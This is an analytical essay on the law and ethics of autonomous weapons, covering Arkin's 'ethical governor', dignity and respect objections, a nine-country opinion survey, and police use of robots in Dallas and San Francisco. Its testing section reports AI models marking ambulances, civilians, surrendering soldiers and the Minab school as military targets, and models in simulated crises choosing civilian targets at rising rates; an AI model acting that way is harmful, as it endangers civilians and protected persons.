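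Müller answers that the commander can make this judgement beforehand. If a commander has good reason to believe that only the enemy's navy will be in an area of ocean, a weapon that attacks within it can meet the requirement without making any judgement itself. This works until the commander's judgement goes out of date, which may take hours on an empty sea but perhaps less than ten minutes in a market street.

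The rule of precaution is therefore especially important here, because a person or machine has to notice that the facts have changed and stop the attack. Noticing new arrivals is mostly a matter of perception, and machines may be able to help. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or the symbols on humanitarian sites.

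Other facts are not visible at the moment of attack. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school beside a military complex in Minab, Iran, killing about 165 people, many of them schoolgirls. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* (2026) suggests that the attackers may have used outdated targeting information. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that US officials confirmed AI helped process intelligence in the wider operation, but this does not show that software picked the school. If the information was out of date, the failure was in not checking it, and a weapon with perfect aim would have done the same harm.

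### Arkin's case for machines over soldiers

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin accepted that armed machines would make mistakes but claimed that they could eventually behave better than human soldiers. A machine does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it has not clearly identified a target. It need not feel fear, anger or a desire for revenge. It may have better sensors and can combine more information in the time available. Arkin also thought it could avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which he cited as part of the reason the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A machine working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, which might deter some.

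For evidence on soldiers, he relied heavily on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's Office. About 10% of soldiers and Marines said they had hit or kicked noncombatants or damaged Iraqi property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels.

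These figures are disturbing, but none gives the rate of unlawful killing, which is what Arkin needed to know. Most concern attitudes, and the one about conduct combines kicking someone with breaking a door. An official in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat noncombatants. That may be true of torture, but it is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreatment, which the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* also reported. Soldiers' behaviour can also improve. A 2011 study in The Lancet, which MDedge's *Iraqi Civilians Hit Hard by Suicide Bombs* summarises, found that an ethics course improved troops' self-reported conduct towards noncombatants.

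Arkin's point about self-preservation is better, but it supports remotely operated weapons just as much, since a drone pilot a thousand miles away has no need to shoot first either. A machine also holds its fire under uncertainty only if people set it to. AI Frontiers' *How AI Is Eroding the Norms of War* reports that Ukraine, under pressure from Russian violations, has changed its drone-training protocols to treat relatively ambiguous targets as threats. Anger and fear can therefore affect a machine's behaviour through the people who configure it.

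### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's laboratory at Georgia Tech also built a prototype of what it called an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. (The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.) The team tested it around 2009 on a simulated drone. It works in five steps:

1. The drone's other software proposes an attack. For the tests, the team set it to attack any enemy it identified, so that the governor would have something to stop.
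2. The governor turns sensor data and mission orders into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark". A target counts as identified only if the system's certainty passes a threshold that people set before the mission.
3. It checks these statements against a list of prohibitions from the law of war and the mission's own rules. A single breach blocks the attack.
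4. It checks whether the mission's rules positively require an attack on this sort of target. If they do not, it holds fire.
5. It takes the most effective weapon available and searches for the release point that would do the least harm. If the harm is still too great for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon will do, it holds fire.

The fifth step uses a table with five levels of military importance. A target at the lowest level justifies no collateral damage, one at the second level justifies "low" damage, and one at the top level justifies "high" damage. The team made up these values for the demonstration.

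In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, the drone found an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, an apartment building on another and a parked taxi nearby. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

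The tests show that a program can apply legal rules consistently once it has the facts. Supplying those facts is most of the problem, and in these tests the simulation had already identified the soldiers and the taxi. The program had a rule to hold fire on targets who had surrendered or been wounded and to notify friendly forces to take them prisoner. But it depended on another part of the system to detect the surrender, which the Red Cross doubts a machine can do. Arkin acknowledged this and listed distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

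The taxi example also shows how the programmers' value judgements were built into the program. The simulated drone carried smaller missiles, with a danger radius for civilians of 20 feet against 2,000 for the bomb, but the team gave them only a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The program starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first acceptable result, so once the bomb passed, it never checked whether a missile would have spared the taxi. A human officer might also have chosen the bomb, but here the programmers had effectively made the choice in advance by setting the order of the search. That fits poorly with the duty to do everything feasible to keep civilian harm low.

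### What people have built and tested since

Arkin's group later adapted the governor for health-care robots, Arkin told Robohub. The nearest military successor is ASIMOV, a programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its seven contractors are trying to work out how to measure the ethical difficulty of a situation and an autonomous weapon's readiness to handle it. The programme does not build weapons or the software that runs them. "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible", its manager said when DARPA (2024) announced the contracts. The programme is 24 months long, according to Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*. DARPA promised to make the work public, but no results appear to be out as of December 2026.

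DVIDS's *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) describes West Point cadets' work with training software that gives an ethical score to a commander's decisions about when to use autonomous weapons. The software tests the person rather than the machine.

Most of the public test data from 2025 and 2026 concerns general-purpose AI models rather than weapons. In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI published a perception test. According to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, its researchers gave 14 models about 200 drone views of a simulated battlefield in eastern Ukraine and asked them to draw boxes around military targets. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene,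 14 separate civilians. Several models marked surrendering soldiers.

Vals also showed the models real satellite photographs of Minab. Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69% of responses to plain requests, twice the rate of any other company's model. OpenAI's three models never marked it, but this is limited evidence that they recognized the school, because at least one of them rarely marked anything in the drone scenes. An Anthropic spokesperson said in NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* that the test assessed image recognition, not competence in real operations, and that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Vals notes that such models are still too slow for live use on a drone. The results show that some of the best general models available still fail at the kind of recognition the Red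 Cross is worried about, though they do not predict how a purpose-built targeting system would perform.

Models seem to do better when they judge a situation from a written description. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with dilemmas such as human shields and military sites next to protected ones. The leading closed models mostly recommended lawful actions, but small models designed to run on portable hardware recommended unlawful ones in close to 70% of cases. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed information or compressed the models to save memory. Asking the models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. The poor results for small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link can use only the computer it carries.

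An episode from December 2025 illustrates the gap between the two tasks. A user of the Pentagon's new chatbot reportedly asked about a commander who orders a second missile against two survivors clinging to a wrecked boat, and the chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal". Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously illegal’* adds that an anonymous military source got a similar answer. US forces had killed two survivors of a boat strike in similar circumstances that September. The chatbot gave a better answer than the people who carried out that strike, but the user had already told it the men were survivors, whereas a weapon would have had to identify them as survivors without being told.

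Some evidence also counts against the idea that software stays level-headed as a conflict wears on. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises with three models that are now old. All three chose civilian targets, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Although the models presumably felt no anger, their average score for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The stakes may also have risen, which could justify some of the increase, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

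Field data is scarcer still. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* reports that the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone used in Ukraine, can finish an attack by itself after a person has picked the target, but that such weapons are less accurate than skilled humans. That comparison is about hitting a target, not choosing one lawfully. The Lieber Institute cites a 10% error rate for targets that software generated in Gaza and Israeli operators approved in about 20 seconds each. This figure combines the software's errors with the operators' failures to catch them. No armed force appears to have published how often an autonomous weapon mistakes civilians for fighters in combat. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, notes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI are untested.

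### A mistaken shooting in Afghanistan

Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst in August 2009. They were 20 hours into a firefight when radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. Snipers with high-power scopes reported enemy movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded, one of whom nearly lost his sight. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

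Ramos concludes that machines should inform such decisions but not make them, at least in close combat on the ground. He thinks software that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But he argues for keeping the human because soldiers infer intent and weigh social cues, whereas a computer only compares pixels with statistical patterns.

The shooting is not very good evidence for this. An experienced, well-equipped human made the judgement, and it was wrong. The error looks a little like Arkin's scenario fulfilment, though if every input really pointed the same way, Ramos may simply have reasoned well from bad information. A machine with the same reports would probably have fired too. Ramos clearly took responsibility afterwards, which a machine could not do. That matters a great deal for deciding who answers for a killing, but it did not protect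 the two men who were shot.

### What comparison would settle the matter

Müller calls compliance an empirical question, and he seems to be right, at least about perception. But we can't settle it with the usual figure for human error, which is a share of casualties rather than an error rate. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, found that misidentification was behind about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The share could be the same whether soldiers wrongly fired in one encounter in a hundred or one in a million, because it leaves out the times they looked at a civilian and did not shoot.

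A fair test would put people and machines through the same encounters, including many in which the right answer is to do nothing. It would also have to count the fighters each failed to fire on, since a weapon that never fires would never wrongly shoot anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that soldiers wrongly fire in one of every 1,000 encounters with civilians. To be 95% confident that a machine does no worse, testers would need about 3,000 such encounters without a wrongful shot, because a machine exactly as bad as the soldiers would get through that many without an error about 5% of the time. The result would hold only for encounters like those in the test.

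The comparison also depends on which humans the machine is measured against. Arkin's argument is most persuasive when the machine is compared with exhausted infantry under fire. It is weaker for a drone crew that has watched a house for an hour, and weaker still for a soldier with the kind of warning software Ramos wanted. If armies can provide that software, an autonomous weapon has to outperform a soldier who uses it, which is much harder than outperforming a frightened young soldier without it.

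Deception is probably the hardest thing to test. Enemies hide weapons and dress as civilians, and people in Zaporizhzhia have already disguised propane tanks to fool image recognition. If fighters discover that raised hands make a drone turn away, some will raise their hands and then carry on fighting, although the law forbids feigning surrender in order to attack. The drone's owners must then either accept that it is easy to fool or loosen the rule and kill people who are really surrendering. Soldiers face the same dilemma, but they can treat one suspicious surrender differently from the next, whereas the same trick will tend to work on every drone with identical software. A test on a fixed set of images would not reveal these problems.

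### Missiles at sea, front lines and cities

Some weapons already meet the legal tests reasonably well in narrow settings. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that the US has for decades used defences, including the Phalanx ship's gun and the Aegis and Patriot systems, that can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. Müller explains that a commander lets the Phalanx fire on its own only when fast, missile-like objects are almost certainly hostile. The commander therefore makes the difficult judgement before the gun fires. A missile also cannot surrender and has no civilians on board, and radar can measure its speed and course well.

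This reasoning applies to missiles, but not to everything that flies over the sea. The Vincennes carried Aegis, but its crew made the decision to fire, and they shot down an airliner. An autonomous weapon permitted to attack aircraft over a busy strait would also need to distinguish airliners from military aircraft.

GIGA (2026), a German research institute, ranks demilitarised zones as the least difficult setting on land, followed by front lines and then cities. It reasons that a demilitarised zone should be relatively simple because it has no civilians. That is true for telling civilians from combatants, but someone walking across the zone may be a defector. Front lines also have relatively few civilians in many places, but most wounded and surrendering soldiers are there. A weapon that attacks only armoured vehicles might be lawful on front lines well before one that attacks people.

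In cities all these difficulties occur together, and no public evidence shows that an autonomous weapon can deal with them. Limiting the weapon to attacking vehicles helps less there than at the front. Software may recognise a tank in a street with near-perfect accuracy, but whether the attack is lawful also depends on who is in the building next door and whether they have had time to leave.

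## Whether it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose who dies

Suppose engineers solve all of these problems and build a machine that unlawfully kills fewer people than any soldier would, in cities as well as at sea. Some people would still object to letting it choose whom to kill. *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference* (2024) traces the horror of these weapons to machines having their own ideas of whom to harm, humans having no role in the decision, and machines not knowing enough to be accurate. The imagined machine removes only the worry about accuracy. What remains are objections of principle, which better engineering could not answer. (Whether anyone is responsible when such a weapon does kill wrongly is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

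### Dignity

Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made much the same supposition in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Even if autonomous weapons could comply with the law of war and save lives on average, Heyns asked, might it be inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill? If so, he thought, no level of technical competence could justify using them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

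1. Killing a person in war, even an enemy fighter, is acceptable only if a human being has deliberated about it and accepted the cost of the life lost.
2. A machine cannot do this, because it has neither "morality" nor "mortality".
3. When an autonomous weapon selects a target, no human being deliberates in its place.
4. It is therefore wrong to let the weapon kill, however accurate it is.

The report mentions the complaint that these weapons treat people like vermin, and compares the weapons to a mechanised pesticide. Heyns told the Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Heyns (2017) called such killing "death by algorithm". The report also cites a legal version of the argument from the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that the law of war implicitly requires a human decision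 to use lethal force, so any death without one is arbitrary.

The obvious reply is that artillery also kills people whom no one has considered individually. The gunner at most weighs the deaths that the barrage will probably cause. If the first premise requires someone to consider each life individually, it implies that most artillery fire and bombing is wrong too, which few people who make the argument seem to intend. If it requires only that someone weigh the likely deaths beforehand, a commander who launches an autonomous weapon can do that too, and the third premise is false. Heyns's wording, that "a human being somewhere" must take the decision, seems to allow this looser requirement.

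Heyns accepts the comparison with landmines and says that this concern was among the reasons for banning them. His position is consistent, but it does not address shells, which remain lawful. An autonomous weapon does differ from a shell in that it classifies a person and marks him for death, while a shell merely lands on people. But this difference mostly favours the autonomous weapon. The imagined machine would hold its fire for a medic, whereas a shell kills the medic along with everyone else nearby, so "pesticide" describes the shell better.

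This comparison refutes the claim that autonomous weapons violate dignity in a way that older weapons do not, but it does not answer Heyns's narrower objection that delegation rules out a moment of deliberation where one is feasible. A drone crew that has watched a house for an hour can think about the man inside, and an army loses that deliberation if it replaces the crew with a machine. It loses none if the machine replaces a howitzer, so the strength of the objection depends on what is being replaced.

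Heyns was also worried about losing mercy. Human soldiers are capable of depravity, but they sometimes show grace and compassion beyond what the law requires. Error rates do not measure this compassion, because the law permits soldiers to kill many people they might choose to spare, such as an enemy bathing in a river or a conscript running away.

Suppose that soldiers encounter 100 enemy fighters whom they may lawfully kill. They kill 90, let 10 go out of pity and kill 3 civilians by mistake. A machine in their place kills all 100 fighters and only 1 civilian. It makes fewer mistakes but kills 101 people instead of 93. A commander could program the machine to spare fighters who are bathing or running away, so this is not strictly an objection of principle. But someone would have to anticipate each kind of case, whereas a soldier can feel pity without planning to.

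### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a different argument, which starts from the claim that no list of rules can capture moral judgement. If that is true, and machines can only follow rules, machines cannot replicate moral judgement.

Sparrow makes a similar point against Arkin's "ethical governor", the program that checks a proposed attack against a list of prohibitions. He thinks it rests on an impoverished account of ethics. In his view, philosophers' theories only sketch moral intuitions, which are complex and depend heavily on context. Telling whether a killing is murder requires applying concepts such as intention, rights and legitimacy, and he thinks no set of rules captures why murder is a great evil.

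This objection is persuasive about the governor, but less so about systems that learn from examples, since nobody writes down the rules they use. It also matters less if we suppose that the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, because the difficulty of writing down morality would not have stopped such a machine from reaching the right answers. If no such machine is possible, the objection is that machines will kill the wrong people, which is a worry about accuracy.

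Purves, Jenkins and Strawser therefore needed a further argument for a machine that always chooses as a good person would:

1. A decision to kill is morally deficient unless whoever makes it acts for the right reasons, for instance because the target is a threat to others.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons, even when its choices match those of a good person.
3. So its decisions to kill are morally deficient, even when it picks the right targets.

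Some writers compare the machine to a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is unmoved by the deaths he causes. Most people would probably not want him in the army.

Part of that reaction is surely a prediction that the soldier will break the rules when nobody is watching. This is hard to put aside, but we have to, because the imagined machine does not break the rules more often than other soldiers. The rest of the reaction is mostly a judgement about his character. It is much less clear that his victims suffer a greater wrong, or that an army should replace him with a kinder soldier who hits more civilians. A machine is also not a person with something missing. A rifle has no reasons at all, but nobody thinks this makes a shot morally deficient, because we ask about the reasons of the person who fired it.

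The person who sends an autonomous weapon may likewise act for good reasons. Schieman points out in *The Soldier's Share* that even human soldiers do not act strictly for their own ends, because war is a collective activity and they serve the ends of a political community. He regards the weapon as a sophisticated tool and places moral responsibility on the people who delegate tasks to it. If the weapon is not an agent, as Robillard also argues, it makes little sense to object that it acts for the wrong reasons.

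This reply refutes the claim that nobody acts for the right reasons when an autonomous weapon kills, but only where the sender's reasons cover the killing. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy tanks in a valley, and the crew of one tank climbs out and runs. The machine correctly classifies them as lawful targets and kills them. The commander had a reason to destroy the tank but may never have thought about killing its crew in the open. Soldiers there would have had to find their own reason to kill the crew, or let them go. Many people who die in an artillery barrage are also killed without anyone having considered their situation, so this is not a new wrong, but it is a reason to give such weapons narrow tasks.

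### Respect between enemies

Sparrow's own argument, from 2016, builds on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do intentionally to another person, even in war, must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy because the enemy is fighting meets this standard, since the enemy could recognise that the soldier's attitude is directed at him. Someone who kills an enemy's children to break the enemy's morale does not, because he is using the children as a means to an end. On this view, a soldier who asks whether a stranger might be a civilian, with a right not to be attacked, already acknowledges the stranger's humanity.

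The next premise is that a machine cannot have this relationship with anyone. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, in some sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, so the relationship that makes killing in war permissible is missing.

Sparrow takes this argument seriously but does not rely on it, because the robot can be seen as a tool. The relationship is then between the officer who releases the weapon and the people the officer intends to kill. The officer does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates, and a mine kills whoever happens to trigger it. He adds that many people are uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, so the comparison may count against those weapons rather than in favor of robots. He also points out that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions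 alone, the harder it is to believe that it merely transmits someone's intentions. Still, he accepts that at least some weapons in development probably have no agency. For those, treating the robot as a tool defeats the claim that the relationship is missing.

Sparrow then argues that even if the relationship exists, it is one of disrespect. Whether treatment is respectful depends partly on shared social understandings. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead man no suffering, yet it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks sending a robot to kill expresses a similar contempt for human life, and cites a survey that found strong public hostility to the idea.

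He can also use this to answer people who say that a missile kills in the same way whether a robot or a pilot releases it. If the robot is only a means of killing, then the officer kills by launching a robot, and killing that way can be contemptuous even if the wounds are identical.

Pointing to shells and mines does not defeat this version, because social convention can lead people to condemn one weapon and tolerate a similar one. But Sparrow concedes that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", although he still considers it strong enough to justify a ban. If people get used to robots that kill, using one will no longer express contempt, and nothing in the argument shows why they should not get used to them.

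The analogy with corpses is also imperfect, because an army loses nothing of value by leaving the dead alone, while giving up the imagined machine would lead to more civilian deaths. With the invented numbers above, two more civilians would die so that the army could kill enemy fighters more respectfully. Respect for enemies matters, but that choice would be very hard to justify to the civilians' families.

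### Who would prefer the machine

Those civilians might well prefer the machine themselves. Sparrow discusses the historian Brian Williams's similar claim that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes on militants to the much more destructive operations of the Pakistani army. Sparrow calls this a red herring because the attackers are in effect telling people to accept the risk from machines or face soldiers instead, so any consent is coerced. He also suggests that armies should be held to a standard of never harming civilians deliberately or negligently, so an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten fighters cannot excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three.

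He is right that such a preference does not justify an attack. But if the attack will happen anyway, the preference is still relevant to how the army should carry it out. A prisoner who asks for the milder of two unjust punishments has not consented to either, yet a jailer who ignores the request commits a further wrong. It is difficult to reject the machine for the sake of civilians who would choose it, so their preference limits all three arguments.

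The civilians' preference doesn't defeat the objections, because civilians cannot choose on behalf of the fighters, whom Heyns's objection explicitly covers. In the invented example, a fighter has a one in ten chance of surviving an encounter with soldiers and no chance against the machine, so he has good reason to prefer the soldiers.

### Comparing machines with real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, argued in 2023 that nearly every critique of autonomous weapons assumes an unrealistic human soldier, one who perceives the world accurately, thinks rationally, is immune to negative emotions and reliably does what he intends. According to Heller, decades of psychological research show that biases, emotions and physical limits badly distort people's decisions, particularly in combat. He makes this point against predictions about accuracy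 and also against arguments of principle, such as the claim that a decision to kill requires someone who can suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice.

This is a serious problem for Heyns's picture of a person who deliberates and takes responsibility for each life lost. A soldier who fires at a muzzle flash in the dark is not deliberating about anyone. Many of the killings machines would take over probably already lack what the dignity argument requires.

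However, a standard can be right even if people fail to meet it. Some judges fall asleep in court, but that does not remove a defendant's right to a hearing or justify appointing something incapable of hearing the defendant. Heyns also warned against measuring machines by the minimum standards that apply to soldiers, because soldiers can rise above the minimum. So Heller's critique shows that less would be lost by replacing soldiers with machines than the critics suggest, but it does not show that nothing would be lost.

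Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, objected that Heller treats human soldiers as irredeemably flawed and that comparing them side by side with machines is unproductive. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replied that it is ethically problematic to reject these weapons even if they would kill fewer civilians and cause combatants less unnecessary suffering. He would allow a state to use an autonomous weapon only where the state can show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers.

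Heller calls his argument consequentialist, meaning that it judges weapons by their results. People who think certain ways of killing are wrong whatever the results will reject that starting point, but then they have to say how many additional civilian deaths they would accept to uphold the principle. Heyns's claim that no other consideration could justify these weapons seems to imply that any number would be acceptable. That is very hard to believe if the machine would save a thousand civilians in one battle. The objections of principle are more plausible as something to weigh against lives saved than as grounds for an absolute prohibition.

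### What people in nine countries think

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think public attitudes matter legally as well as morally. They rely on the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899 and says that where no treaty covers a case, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". They argue that if most people find it abhorrent for a machine to choose whom to kill, that is evidence about what the law requires.

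The best recent data come from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between 28 January and 2 March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not, and within each group the AI's role ranged from supporting human decisions to acting alone. Separate questions measured opposition in principle to lethal autonomy, also on a scale from 1 to 7.

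The table gives average scores for three of the six uses and for one statement of principle. The midpoint of the scale is 4.

| Country | AI finds supply routes in satellite images | AI identifies targets for future air strikes | AI system destroys enemy units without human intervention | Agreement that machines should never decide on life and death without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
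| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| US | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

In every country, respondents favoured the non-lethal uses over the lethal ones and rated the autonomous lethal system lowest of the six. People therefore seem to care about the combination of killing and autonomy. But the average for that system fell below the midpoint only in the UK, even though respondents everywhere agreed, mostly very strongly, that machines should never make such decisions without human control.

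The wording probably explains some of this apparent contradiction. The question about the autonomous system described a "defence system" that destroys "enemy units", while the statement of principle mentioned life and death. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a question about an offensive weapon would probably have revealed a stronger link between objecting in principle and opposing the weapon. The averages may also overstate support, because they leave out people who gave no rating. The share who said they could not assess any of the six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France, and people with stronger objections in principle were more likely to leave all six unrated.

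Those objections had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together. The association was stronger for the autonomous lethal system, whose rating was about 0.17 points lower with each additional standard deviation of opposition in principle. But its rating was 0.74 points higher with each additional standard deviation of belief in AI's general benefits. The questions about benefits covered, for example, whether AI will expand the economy and help governments plan, and optimism about economic growth is a weak reason to think it permissible for a machine to choose whom to kill.

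The survey also did not ask people to imagine a machine that makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, so it cannot separate objections in principle from worries about accuracy. It covered no country fighting a major war, such as Ukraine, where people might see the choice differently. Even a perfectly worded survey would show only what people believe, and large majorities have been wrong about moral questions before.

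Opinion does bear on Sparrow's argument, though, because he holds that whether an act is disrespectful depends on what people understand it to express. High agreement with the statement of principle supports him, but lukewarm acceptance of an actual autonomous system counts somewhat against him. Neither is a very good test, since respondents were not asked whether using such a weapon shows contempt for the people it kills.

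## People using machines to kill

None of these objections applies to the robot that police in Dallas, Texas, used to kill Micah Johnson in July 2016, because people drove it by remote control and chose its victim. Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, had shot dead five officers during a protest against police brutality. FOX 5 Atlanta's *No charges against Dallas police for killing July 7 ambush sniper* reports that officers cornered him inside a college building and commanders agreed to send in the robot with explosives. The police set off about a pound of C4, a plastic explosive, near Johnson and killed him. KFYO's *Grand Jury Clears Dallas Police in 2016 Sniper Shooting* reports that no US police department had used a robot in this way before. The police chief, David Brown, said he had made the decision because negotiations had failed.

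In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers. A grand jury there must examine every police shooting, as the prosecutor noted in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*. The decision doesn't establish whether the killing was necessary, and the public can't easily check Brown's reason for it. Officials withheld the negotiation transcripts and ballistic reports, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

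It is at least clear that Brown made the decision, because he said so. The robot, like a rifle, made no choices, so a ban on autonomous weapons would have made no difference.

### San Francisco's vote and the rules since

Six years later, San Francisco considered whether to give police advance permission for such killings. *SF Board of Supervisors Reverses Ruling On Police Using Robots* (Symon, 2022) traces the dispute to AB 481, a California law that made police forces list their military equipment and its uses. San Francisco's police therefore had to state in writing what their robots might do. NPR (2022) reported that the police had no plans to fit the robots with guns but wanted to be able to put explosives on them in extraordinary circumstances.

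San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 on 29 November 2022 to let police use robots to kill. In the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022), the police chief called robots "a last resort option" where deadly force might be needed. A week later, after protests, the supervisors voted unanimously to ban the practice for now and sent the question back to a committee, according to the Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). Gordon Mar, one of the supervisors who switched, had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022) reports.

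Most of the US still has no clear rule on police use of armed drones and robots. Federal aviation rules forbid anyone to fly a drone carrying a "dangerous weapon", but they do not cover a robot that drives or walks, like the one in Dallas. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, slightly overstates the gap when he writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that no laws protect Americans from police who use these machines. He himself told 404 Media (*New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones*) that he did not see how police could legally arm a drone. But he also says that police have ignored other drone rules, or obtained exemptions from them, in recent years.

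Where the law sets no limits, the limits come from police departments' own policies, which can change quickly. New Orleans banned weapons on its police drones outright in 2024. The New Orleans Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (sUAS / Drones)* (2026), a manual with a revision date of 21 June, banned them only "without prior approval, in writing, from the Superintendent of Police". A local activist group noticed the wording and began calling council members, and by 1 July the department had restored the full ban. The department called the June text a draft, although the text had been on its website. According to the Metropolitan Crime Commission, the city council later voted to require quarterly reports on drone flights.

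New York police policy already bars arming robots. A 2026 city council bill would make the ban permanent but would not cover drones, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*.

Massachusetts has come closest to a state law. Its legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime, punishable by prison, to make, sell or operate an armed robot or drone. It exempts the armed forces and, within limits, their contractors. Police could use an armed robot to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when somebody faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They could blow open a door to reach a hostage, but the exceptions do not mention force against a person. A repeat of Dallas would seem to be a crime under this bill, unless the police could show that they meant only to destroy the wall, not to kill the man behind it.

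The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2026 with one vote against. LegiScan's *MA H5444* lists the bill's referral to a Senate committee the next day as the last action, and the formal session ended on 31 July. A similar California bill passed both chambers unanimously in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it would have limited how police could use force through robots, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*.

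### Whether distance and ease make a difference

Even when a person plainly decides to kill, the ordinary law on killing may not be enough if they use a machine, because distance removes the danger to the operator on which self-defence depends. US law lets police use deadly force against somebody who poses an immediate threat of death or serious injury to officers or to other people. An officer who steers a robot from another room is not in danger from the man the robot approaches, so the justification has to come from a threat to somebody else. The British principles of 2010 took roughly the more intuitive view, that the machine is just another weapon and the ordinary law is enough.

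In Dallas, that might have been the officers who would otherwise have had to go in after Johnson. But having the robot weakens this reason too, because officers no longer have to choose between storming the room and leaving him alone. They can send the robot in with a camera or a telephone and wait. Waiting may be dangerous if a gunman can still shoot at people outside or has planted bombs, so the police were not necessarily wrong. But they need to explain why they could not wait, and in Dallas officials withheld the records that might show this.

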